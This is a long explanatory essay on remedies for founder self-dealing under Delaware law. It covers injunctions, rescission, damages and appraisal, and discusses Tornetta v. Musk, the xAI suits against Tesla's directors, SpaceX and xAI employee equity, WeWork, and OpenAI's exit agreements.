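Shareholders who sue directly for their own losses keep what they win, while the money from a derivative suit goes to the company. Delaware courts decide which kind of suit applies by asking who suffered the harm and who would receive the recovery. When a company overpays a founder's other business, the company has lost the money, so the claim is normally derivative. In *Brookfield v. Rosson* (2021), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the claim is also normally derivative when a company overpays its controller in shares, diluting other shareholders' votes.

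Suppose a founder owns 20% of company A, which overpaid his company B by $1 billion, and a court in a derivative suit orders him to repay A in full. His A shares gain $200 million from the repayment, so his net cost is $800 million. In a direct suit, he would also pay $800 million, to compensate the other shareholders for their loss. But the derivative payment goes to a company whose board he may control, and it benefits whoever owns the shares when it arrives, so a pension fund that sold its shares a month earlier gets nothing.

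When a court orders a controller to repay its company, the controller can get back much of the value through its own shares. In 2011 a Delaware judge found that Southern Peru Copper had overpaid its controller, Grupo México, for a mining company, and ordered Grupo México to repay about $2 billion, including interest. By then Grupo México owned about four-fifths of Southern Peru, so the outside shareholders' part was worth only about $350 million after a legal fee of roughly $300 million.

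### Stopping a deal, undoing it or paying for it

| Remedy | When it is available | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Injunction | Before the deal closes | Outside shareholders, who avoid the harm |
| Rescission | After closing, if the court can return everyone to their earlier position | Whoever gave something up in the deal |
| Damages | When the shareholder proves the size of the loss | The company in a derivative suit, shareholders in a direct one |
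| Surrender of profits | When a disloyal insider gained from the breach | Usually the company |
| Appraisal | In some mergers, without proof of wrongdoing | Only shareholders who demand it |
| Settlement | When the parties agree and, in a derivative or class suit, the judge approves | The company or the shareholders, depending on the suit |

To get an injunction, a shareholder must normally show that she is likely to win the case and that money could not repair the harm later. Lost voting power fits the second requirement well because it is hard to price. In late 2026 the Court of Chancery blocked a stock restructuring designed to keep the founders of Cloudflare, an internet services company, in control, according to Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court*. The court let Cloudflare seek immediate review and scheduled a January hearing on Meta's similar plan for non-voting shares.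 The investors who sued Meta say its plan would let Mark Zuckerberg sell billions of dollars of stock without giving up control, Law360 reported.

An injunction does not help shareholders who learn about a deal too late to block it. SpaceX's purchase of xAI, for example, closed two days after the companies signed the agreement.

Rescission cancels a completed deal and returns what each side gave. The Delaware Supreme Court's *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2025) describes it as an extreme remedy that judges often refuse because too much has changed since the deal. Delaware judges have declined to unwind a property deal after more than four years and the sale of a business after nearly five. Unwinding SpaceX's purchase of xAI would be at least as hard, since SpaceX has repaid xAI's lenders and sold shares in the merged company to the public.

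If rescission is justified but a court cannot practically undo the deal, the judge can award rescissory damages, the equivalent in money. These can be far larger than ordinary damages. Suppose a company sells its founder an AI business for $1 billion when it is worth $1.2 billion, and by the time of judgment it is worth $5 billion. Ordinary damages are $200 million, while rescissory damages could be $4 billion. Delaware judges rarely award rescissory damages, partly because shareholders often fail to produce enough evidence.

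A judge can also order disgorgement, which makes a disloyal insider give up his profit. In a 2007 case about the drug company Valeant, its former president had to return a $3 million bonus. The court does not have to put everyone back where they started to order this remedy. But disgorgement can be worth much less than damages if most of the benefit went to other people. In the earlier example, where A overpaid B by $1 billion and the founder owned 45% of B, his net gain was only $250 million.

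A shareholder who rejects a merger can seek an appraisal, in which a court sets the fair value of her shares and she receives that amount in cash. The court may set it below the merger price. After Michael Dell's 2013 buyout, a judge valued the shares at $17.62, 28% more than the buyers had paid, but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed him in 2017 for giving the market evidence too little weight. A court appraising a private AI company would have no such evidence.

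Tesla's shareholders probably would not have had appraisal rights in a merger with SpaceX. Texas, like Delaware, generally denies these rights to holders of listed shares who receive other listed shares. A buyer's shareholders usually have none either.

### Tornetta v. Musk

Musk's 2018 award gave him options to buy Tesla shares in twelve equal parts. He earned one part each time Tesla met both a new market value target, from $100 billion to $650 billion, and a revenue or profit target. By January 2023 he had earned all 304 million options. Bell, Kristy and colleagues value the award at $56 billion in *Open for Business*.

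Richard Tornetta, who owned nine Tesla shares, sued over Musk's pay award at Tesla in June 2018. After a five-day trial, Judge Kathaleen McCormick ruled in January 2024 that Musk had controlled the process that set his own pay and that Tesla's directors had not proved the award fair. She found no evidence that the board had bargained with Musk over the award's size, and the board had not compared it with other chief executives' pay. The directors argued that no comparable companies existed, but she thought the comparison mattered more for an award this unusual.

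McCormick canceled the entire award. This seemed practical because Musk had not exercised any of the options and nobody else had an interest in them. She also thought he would still be compensated, since the rise in Tesla's share price had added tens of billions of dollars to the value of his existing shares.

Tesla then asked its shareholders to approve the same award again and sent them a copy of McCormick's opinion. A majority of the disinterested shares voted in favor in June 2024. McCormick refused to change her decision that December, because no Delaware court had allowed a company to use a vote held after a trial to reverse the result. She also found that Tesla's new explanation to shareholders was misleading.

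The Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's Tesla option award on December 19, 2025. The justices disagreed about whether Musk and the directors had breached their duties, so they decided the case on the remedy alone. Rescission has to return both sides to their original positions, and canceling the options could not give Musk back his six years of work. The gain on his existing shares did not count as payment, because Tesla had not given him those shares for that work.

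McCormick had also faulted the directors for not offering a figure between the full award and nothing. The directors replied that they could hardly defend the award as fair while proposing a smaller one, and the Supreme Court agreed that finding an alternative was not the directors' job. Tornetta had asked the court to cancel only the first three parts, a quarter of the options, but later dropped that argument. He had not asked for rescissory damages or disgorgement. The justices quoted an earlier decision that "equity is not a license to make stuff up" and, without evidence for any other amount, awarded $1.

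The decision is reasonable with respect to Musk's work. Tesla's shareholders had gained hundreds of billions of dollars while he met the targets, and canceling all of his pay would have let Tesla keep the benefit of his work without paying for it. But the decision also lets a founder keep an entire deal that a trial judge found unfair, if he has performed his side and the shareholder has no good evidence of a fair price. The Tesla shareholders who sued over the SolarCity deal made a similar mistake when they relied entirely on the claim that SolarCity was worthless.

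By the same reasoning, a computing lease would be hard to undo, since a company cannot return computing time it has already used. A shareholder challenging one should therefore bring evidence of the market rent and ask for the difference between that and the rent charged.

Tornetta's lawyers received more than Tesla did. They had asked for more than $5 billion, and McCormick had awarded them $345 million. The Supreme Court reduced the award to four times the normal value of their hours, a total Tesla had earlier calculated as $54.5 million. The court reasoned that they should still be paid because their work had benefited Tesla and its shareholders.

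### The Tesla directors' pay settlement

A Detroit pension fund for police officers and firefighters recovered much more from Tesla's directors. It sued in 2020 over what the directors had paid themselves and settled for $735 million in July 2023. The directors agreed to return $458.6 million in options and $276.6 million in cash or stock, according to Fortune (2023). They also gave up board pay for 2021 through 2023, worth about $184 million. Fortune (2025) reported that the Court of Chancery approved the settlement in January 2025.

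A settlement can also change how a board works. Tesla agreed to hire an independent consultant on directors' pay, and The D&O Diary reported that the board's compensation committee accepted measures to protect its oversight and independence. Such terms are hard to value. They were probably a weaker deterrent than returning the money, because a consultant can warn directors that they are overpaying themselves but cannot stop them.

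The lawyers' fee led to a dispute over what Tesla had received. The Court of Chancery awarded the lawyers $176.1 million, based on the full value of the settlement. The Delaware Supreme Court cut the fee to $70.9 million in January 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Delaware’s Supreme Court Slashes Legal Fees in Tesla Director Pay Lawsuit* (2026).

Legal Newsline reported that Tesla had canceled the 3.1 million returned options, which were worth about $148 each to the directors, and put the underlying shares into its employee stock pool. This brought Tesla no cash. Tesla argued in its brief that the options had been worth no more than $19.9 million to the company. The Supreme Court excluded them from the fee calculation because a judge setting a fee in a derivative suit should normally count only benefits to the company, as A&O Shearman's *Delaware Supreme Court Finds Attorneys’ Fee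 Award Excessive In Excessive Compensation Case* (2026) explains.

Tesla's shareholders gained from the cancellation of the directors' options, because the directors could no longer use them to buy shares far below the market price. The ruling fits the logic of a derivative suit, but it gives lawyers a reason to prefer cash settlements, even when outside shareholders would benefit more if insiders gave up options or votes. After the lawyers' reduced fee, Tesla kept about $206 million in cash or stock.

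### Getting the company's records

Most big Delaware cases begin with a shareholder's request for company records. Since March 2025, Senate Bill 21 has required the shareholder to describe her purpose and the records she wants "with reasonable particularity", and the records must relate specifically to that purpose.

The law lists what she can normally get. The list includes the following:

- the charter and bylaws
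- minutes of board and committee meetings, and the materials directors received for their decisions
- three years of annual financial statements
- questionnaires in which directors and officers report facts about their independence

The questionnaires could be useful against directors who are the founder's friends, though they contain only what each director chose to report. A judge can order the company to produce other specific records only if the shareholder shows a compelling need and proves by clear and convincing evidence that the records are essential. If the company never kept minutes, the judge can order it to provide the nearest equivalent, which reduces the incentive to leave no formal record.

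Judges have limited shareholders' access to emails in some cases even without the new list. In a dispute over The Trade Desk's move to Nevada, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld a ruling that the advertising technology company did not have to produce directors' emails, according to Law360's *Del. Justices Back Trade Desk In Nevada Records Fight*. Companies can fairly object to searching thousands of messages because one shareholder is suspicious. But shareholders may need emails to show that directors approved a deal to please the founder, because directors rarely record that motive in the minutes.

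### How a merger can end a suit

A shareholder must own shares in a company to bring a derivative suit on its behalf, and must normally keep them until the case ends. In *Lewis v. Anderson* (1984), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a shareholder who loses her shares in a merger also loses her right to continue the suit. The claim passes to the buyer, which can pursue or drop it. The main exceptions are mergers carried out solely to end such suits and reorganizations that leave her ownership essentially unchanged.

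The rule makes sense when an unrelated buyer pays for the company, including its legal claims, but it works badly when the person accused of wrongdoing owns the buyer. In *Brookfield*, shareholders of the power company TerraForm claimed that it had sold shares too cheaply to its controller, Brookfield. Brookfield then bought the rest of TerraForm, so a derivative suit could not continue, and the court held that the shareholders had no direct claim over the share sale either.

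Shareholders may still be able to sue directly over the merger, arguing that the price left out the value of a legal claim that the buyer would never bring. They need to show that the claim was strong and large enough to matter.

If SpaceX had bought Tesla, shareholders suing on Tesla's behalf over xAI would probably have lost their right to continue. Tesla's claim would have passed to a company that Musk controls and that owns xAI.

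### The Delaware suits over xAI

Three sets of Tesla shareholders sued Musk and other directors in Delaware in May and June 2024, according to the Court of Chancery's *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2026). Rhode Island's public employee pension fund accused Musk of taking a corporate opportunity from Tesla by founding xAI, and of having Tesla employees work for Twitter and xAI. The Cleveland Bakers and Teamsters Pension Fund and two individuals made similar claims, and also alleged that he had diverted Tesla's chips to X and xAI and used Tesla's data to develop xAI's products. Both suits accused the other directors of failing to supervise him. The third suit, by Michael Perry, concerned alleged insider trading.

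The Cleveland fund sued on June 13, nine days after CNBC reported the chip swap. Later that day, holders of 63% of Tesla's shares approved the company's move to Texas and a bylaw sending derivative suits to Texas courts.

Musk and Tesla's other directors argued that Delaware was the wrong place for the suits and that the shareholders should have asked Tesla's board to act first. On April 13, 2026, Judge Bonnie David dismissed all three suits because of the bylaw. She reasoned that shareholders have no permanent right to a particular court, that Tesla had announced the bylaw before anyone sued, and that it took effect before any real litigation. She declined to compare Texas law with Delaware's and did not address whether Musk had done anything wrong.

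When Perry asked Tesla for its records in 2023, he signed an agreement to bring any resulting suit only in Delaware. The judge held that the agreement bound Perry but did not prevent Tesla from insisting on Texas. Jessica Erickson, a law professor, warned in Bloomberg Law's *Musk Move to Shift Tesla Cases to Texas Puts Pressure on Delaware* that a company could respond to a damaging records request by quickly moving to another state before the shareholder sued. Tesla's case is a weaker example because the company had already scheduled the vote when the shareholders sued.

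The shareholders appealed to the Delaware Supreme Court on May 13, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Investors Look to Revive Final Delaware Cases Against Musk* (2026). If the dismissal stands, they would have to start again in Texas. Tesla has conceded that Delaware law would still determine whether Musk breached his duties before the move, so they should not need to prove fraud or intentional misconduct. But Tesla might argue that a new suit must meet its 3% ownership threshold for derivative suits, even though it adopted that threshold a year after they first sued. Texas also generally allows only four years to sue for breach of fiduciary duty. Musk founded xAI in March 2023, so that period could end in 2027.

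#### Whether xAI was Tesla's opportunity

A Delaware court would ask whether Tesla could afford to pursue the opportunity, whether it was in Tesla's line of business, whether Tesla had an interest in it, and whether taking it put Musk in conflict with his duties. Tesla had more than $20 billion in cash and investments when Musk founded xAI, and was already developing AI for its cars and robots. In January 2024, Musk said he would rather build AI outside Tesla unless he had more votes, which also suggests that Tesla could have done some of this work.

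Musk could answer that a chatbot is not part of a carmaker's business, and that xAI's investors and researchers would not have joined Tesla on the same terms. His argument is good for the chatbot but weaker for models that Tesla later wanted for its cars and robots. The claims about staff, chips and data do not depend on this argument, because those already belonged to Tesla or were due to it.

#### What a court could award now

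Charles Guth, president of the candy company Loft, acquired control of Pepsi-Cola in the 1930s and used Loft's money and employees to build it up. In *Guth v. Loft* (1939), the leading Delaware case on corporate opportunities, the Delaware Supreme Court made him give his Pepsi shares to Loft.

Musk's xAI shares have become SpaceX shares, but that need not defeat a similar claim, because a court can trace their value into whatever replaced them. Forbes estimated that he owned about 49% of xAI before SpaceX bought it, a stake worth about $120 billion at the merger price. Tesla could not expect to recover nearly that much, because some of the stake came from his ownership of X and much of xAI's value came from money he and outside investors put in. A court might also allow him some compensation for his work, as a Delaware judge once did for two disloyal insiders who had served for eleven years.

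A court could no longer realistically give xAI to Tesla, because SpaceX's public shareholders now own part of it. The court would more likely order Musk to pay money or surrender some SpaceX shares.

The other claims are easier to value but much smaller. The claim over the delayed chips, for example, would be worth about $22 million for each month Tesla could have used them.

### Challenges to the later deals

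Electrek's *SpaceX bails out xAI in mega-deal* refers to a shareholder suit over Tesla's $2 billion investment in xAI but does not name the court or the shareholder. Such a suit would have to overcome Tesla's 3% ownership threshold. Tesla has also made a paper profit on the investment, so to recover damages, the plaintiff would have to show that the January 2026 price was too high.

If SpaceX paid too much for xAI, the loss was SpaceX's, so its shareholders would normally have to sue derivatively and meet the same 3% requirement. A claim that xAI paid too much for X in 2025 would be even harder for shareholders to bring, because it belonged to xAI, whose outside shareholders gave up their shares in the 2026 merger. Under the usual rule, SpaceX now decides whether to pursue that claim, and Musk would be the main defendant.

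## How employees are affected

An engineer paid in her company's stock is an outside shareholder with both her job and her savings at risk, and she usually has fewer protections than a fund that bought shares. Before the company goes public, she generally can't sell her shares without its consent, and she sees little of its accounts. She also has to challenge her own boss if she wants to object to one of the founder's deals.

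### How stock pay works

An option is the right to buy a share at a fixed exercise price, usually the share's value on the day of the grant. An option with a $10 exercise price is worth $40 if the share rises to $50, but it is worthless if the share falls below $10, unless the price recovers. A restricted stock unit, or RSU, is a promise to deliver a share later at no cost, so it keeps some value even when the price falls. Both vest, meaning the employee earns them gradually by staying. On one of SpaceX's schedules, a quarter of the RSUs vest after a year and the rest vest quarterly. Someone who leaves early normally loses the unvested part.

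Even vested options can be hard to keep. Many private companies give departing employees about 90 days to exercise them. Someone with 10,000 options at $10, on shares now worth $50, would need $100,000 to buy the shares and, at a 40% tax rate, another $160,000 for tax on the gain. She might then be unable to sell the shares for years.

Employees typically hold ordinary shares, which rank behind investors' preferred shares. At the end of 2025, xAI's preferred shareholders had a claim to the first $31.7 billion from any sale of the company. If xAI had sold for less than that, its staff could have received nothing for their shares.

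Few employees can judge these risks. Law professor Anat Alon-Beck's *Bargaining Inequality* (2022) describes large private companies that refuse to show employees valuations or financial statements even when asked. Federal rules require a private company that issues more than $10 million of stock pay in a year to provide financial statements. But for options, the company only has to provide them before the employee exercises, when she may already have worked there for years.

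### Who chooses the price and the date

Private companies sometimes hold share sales, often called tender offers, in which the company or investors it approves buy employees' stock at a set price. In 2025 SpaceX bought back 14 million shares from current and former employees for $522 million, or about $37 each after adjusting for its later stock split. It used very different prices over the following year.

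| Date | Price per share | What SpaceX used it for |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $37.00 | Exercise price of new options |
| October 2025 | $42.40 | Exercise price of new options |
| December 2025 | $84.20 | Sale of employees' shares |
| February 2026 | $105.32 | Tax on xAI employees' shares |
| June 2026 | $135.00 | Public offering |

An employee who sold shares for $37 each got little more than a quarter of the offering price. Employees who received options with an exercise price of $42.40 did very well, including SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell. Her 3.5 million options from October 2025 had gained about $148 million on paper by December, though none vest before September 2027. An outside appraiser set the exercise price, and SpaceX's value may really have risen that fast.

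When the company buys back stock from its employees, a founder who owns shares benefits from a low price. If the company pays employees $500 million for stock worth $600 million, the remaining shareholders gain $100 million, and a founder with 45% of the company gets about $45 million of that. The board also decides when to hold a sale, and it may know about a coming merger when the employees don't.

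A public offering gives employees a market price for their shares, but they usually cannot sell right away. Existing shareholders typically sign a lock-up, a promise not to sell for about 180 days. Fortune (2026) explains that lock-ups reassure new buyers, but that the price often falls when they end because so much stock becomes available at once. SpaceX therefore released shares in stages. Holders under the 180-day lock-up could sell 20% of their shares just after the company's first earnings report, 7% on each of five later dates, and 28% after the third-quarter results. They could sell another 10% early if the stock traded at least 30% above the offering price.

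These terms were better for most employees than for Musk, who had to wait 366 days. But before the first earnings report, the stock had fallen enough that Musk was no longer a trillionaire, according to The New York Times' *SpaceX’s bumpy ride on the stock market may get bumpier*.

### What X, xAI and SpaceX employees got in the mergers

In March 2023, X gave all its employees restricted stock units (RSUs) that would vest only if the company was sold or went public. It dropped that condition in 2025, which added $588 million to its recorded pay costs. When xAI bought X, each X unit became 2.776 xAI units, which became about two post-split SpaceX shares when SpaceX bought xAI. Each original X unit was therefore worth about $269 at the offering price, compared with the $45 at which X had reportedly valued its new RSUs in October 2023.

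X employees who stayed gained a lot, but if the exchange ratio overvalued X, some of that gain may have come at the expense of xAI's employees. They had joined a young company without X's $12 billion of debt, and after the merger they owned a smaller share of a company that had that debt.

xAI's staff had more choice in the second merger. Under SpaceX's merger agreement, current and former workers other than Musk could take $75.46 in cash for each vested ordinary share or RSU. For vested options, they could take the difference between $75.46 and the exercise price. Employees were not penalized for holding ordinary shares instead of preferred ones. They could also mix cash and stock. Unvested awards became SpaceX awards on the same schedule.

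The cash turned out to be the worse choice, since the SpaceX stock offered for each xAI share was worth $96.73 at the offering price. But the stock was riskier, and employees had to decide by February 27, 2026, almost three months before SpaceX published its accounts. The merger had closed the day it was announced. According to Briefly's *XAI shares Q&A with staff on what they can expect*, xAI told workers that day that they would learn later how it affected their equity.

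SpaceX's employees had no such choice, and many held non-voting Class C shares. The 97 million Class C shares outstanding before the merger were worth about $51 billion at the merger price. In the earlier illustration, where SpaceX's overpayment transferred $80 billion to xAI's shareholders, their holders would have lost about $4 billion.

### Moving staff and hiring deals

A founder can also have one company's employees work for another company the founder controls. After buying Twitter in 2022, Musk brought in about 50 Tesla employees to help review its engineering. He later testified that they had volunteered and worked after hours. Some may have enjoyed it, but a request from the chief executive is hard to refuse, and the work did not raise the value of their Tesla stock.

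An employee who moves permanently usually gives up her unvested stock, so she depends on the new company to replace it. The move can be very profitable, as it probably was for engineers who left Tesla for xAI early. The colleagues who stay behind hold stock in a company that has lost some of its best people. Moves are not always easy, though. Briefly reported that regulations barred xAI's staff from working directly with SpaceX's without approval.

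Unrelated companies can produce a similar split through a hiring deal, in which a large company licenses a startup's technology and hires its leaders without buying the startup. In July 2025 Google agreed to pay about $2.4 billion in such a deal with Windsurf, which made AI coding software. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, and about 40 others. Roughly half the money reportedly went to investors and half to pay packages for the people Google hired. Most of Windsurf's 250 or so employees stayed behind, and many recent hires stood to get nothing.

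Mohan had a conflict of interest even though he did not control Google. He was negotiating for Windsurf with his next employer, which could have paid Windsurf any money it put into his pay package. Three days after the Google deal, another startup, Cognition, agreed to buy the rest of Windsurf. It promised all the remaining employees a share of the proceeds and waived the first-year wait for vesting. Within weeks it laid off some of them and offered the others buyouts.

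Nvidia's deal with the chip startup Groq in December 2025, reportedly worth $20 billion, gave staff better terms from the start. Axios reported that employees would be paid for their vested shares whether they joined Nvidia or stayed at Groq, and that newer employees would not have to complete their first year to qualify. Negotiators therefore choose whether to leave staff out of such deals.

### WeWork

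Employees fared much worse at WeWork. Its co-founder Adam Neumann held most of the votes and part-owned several buildings that the company rented. WeWork paid about $21 million under those leases from 2016 to mid-2019 and owed about $237 million more over their remaining terms. In July 2019 it also gave $5.9 million of equity to a company controlled by Neumann and his co-founder, in exchange for trademark rights to the word "we". An outside appraiser had supported the price, but it is hard to see why the co-founders, rather than WeWork, owned the name.

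These sums were small for a company that lost $1.9 billion in 2018. They mattered mainly as evidence that the board seldom refused Neumann. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2019 that he had already taken out more than $700 million by selling shares and borrowing against them.

WeWork had to disclose its dealings with Neumann when it filed to go public that August. Private investors had valued it at $47 billion in January, but by mid-September its bankers were discussing a valuation of less than $20 billion. Neumann returned the trademark payment and agreed to reduce his votes from 20 per share to ten, but he still resigned as chief executive on September 24, and WeWork withdrew the offering six days later.

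In October SoftBank, WeWork's largest investor, agreed to a rescue that valued the company at about $8 billion. SoftBank would buy up to $970 million of Neumann's shares, pay him a $185 million consulting fee and lend him about $500 million to repay his banks. Employees could also sell their shares for $19.19 each, but many had options with higher exercise prices, which were worthless at that price. WeWork laid off about 2,400 people in November. It later lowered the exercise price for many of those who stayed.

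SoftBank then canceled the share purchase in April 2020, saying WeWork had not met the deal's conditions. Two independent WeWork directors sued on behalf of shareholders, and so did Neumann. Under a 2021 settlement, SoftBank bought about half as many shares as planned, including roughly $500 million worth from Neumann. WeWork went public that October, filed for bankruptcy in 2023, and left its shareholders with nothing in 2024.

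The prospectus was the check that worked. Public investors learned enough from it to refuse the shares, and their refusal led to the removal of a founder whom the board had not restrained. But the prospectus came too late for employees, who had accepted stock instead of higher salaries for years without seeing most of that information. The directors' lawsuit recovered something for people who still had shares to sell, but nothing for those whose options were worthless.

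### OpenAI's terms for departing staff

A company can also use employees' stock to keep them quiet. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it or reveal the promise itself. Those who refused could lose equity that had already vested. OpenAI could also exclude them from its share sales, which were the main way to turn that equity into cash. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said he had expected to give up about 85% of his family's net worth.

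Sam Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he had not known about the provision allowing it to do so and was "genuinely embarrassed". Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI this power and bore his signature. He may have signed the long documents without reading every clause, but as chief executive he was responsible for them.

Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from the promise. It later said that former staff would have the same access to share sales as current staff. In October 2025 current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of stock at a valuation of $500 billion. The old terms changed because one employee was willing to lose a large amount of money and reporters obtained the documents. Those terms also mattered for conflicts of interest, because former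 employees are often best placed to describe a chief executive's side dealings.

### What employees can do about an unfair deal

An employee whose company breaks its stock agreement can sue for her own loss, so SpaceX's 3% threshold for derivative suits does not stop her. But under SpaceX's stock plan, the board or its committee interprets the awards, and its decisions are "final, binding and conclusive on all persons". The plan does require an employee's consent to any amendment that damages her rights under an existing award. That would help if SpaceX tried to cancel vested options, but not if it overpaid for another of Musk's companies.

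Securities fraud law is more useful when a company buys stock from its employees while hiding good news. Early in 2009, Stiefel Laboratories, a family-controlled drug company, bought back a former employee's shares for about $16,500 each without telling him it was discussing a sale of the company. That April, GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay roughly four times as much per share. A jury awarded him about $1.5 million, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2014. He could point to a specific fact the company had concealed, so an employee who only thinks a disclosed price is unfair has no such claim. At SpaceX, the ban on class actions means an employee would have to pay for a fraud case alone.

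Labor and benefits law can protect pay and severance. After the 2022 layoffs at Twitter, former employees sued for about $500 million in severance. A judge dismissed the case in 2024, but the company, now called X, agreed to settle in August 2025 while the employees were appealing. Federal labor law also protects most employees below management who act together over pay, so they can compare stock grants or jointly question a merger's effect on them. Enforcement can be slow. In 2024, the National Labor Relations Board accused SpaceX of putting unlawful terms in its severance agreements. SpaceX argued that the labor board's structure was unconstitutional, and in August 2025 an appeals court upheld an order that froze the case.

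Employees often have difficulty getting evidence about related-party deals. Someone who holds only options is not yet a shareholder and has no right to inspect company records. Alon-Beck found that some companies also required employees to waive their future inspection rights under Delaware law to receive options, and that a widely used set of venture capital forms had adopted such a waiver. Companies reasonably worry that a departing engineer will take their accounts to a competitor, but a confidentiality agreement would deal with most of that risk while still letting her find out what her stock is worth.

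An employee who already has evidence can take it to the SEC. If her report leads to penalties of more than $1 million, she can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. Companies, including private ones, may not use contracts to stop people from reporting, and in July 2024 whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements had done this. The SEC enforces securities law but not the duty of loyalty, so it could act on a report that SpaceX had lied about the terms of a Valor lease, but probably not on one that it had disclosed the lease honestly and paid too much.
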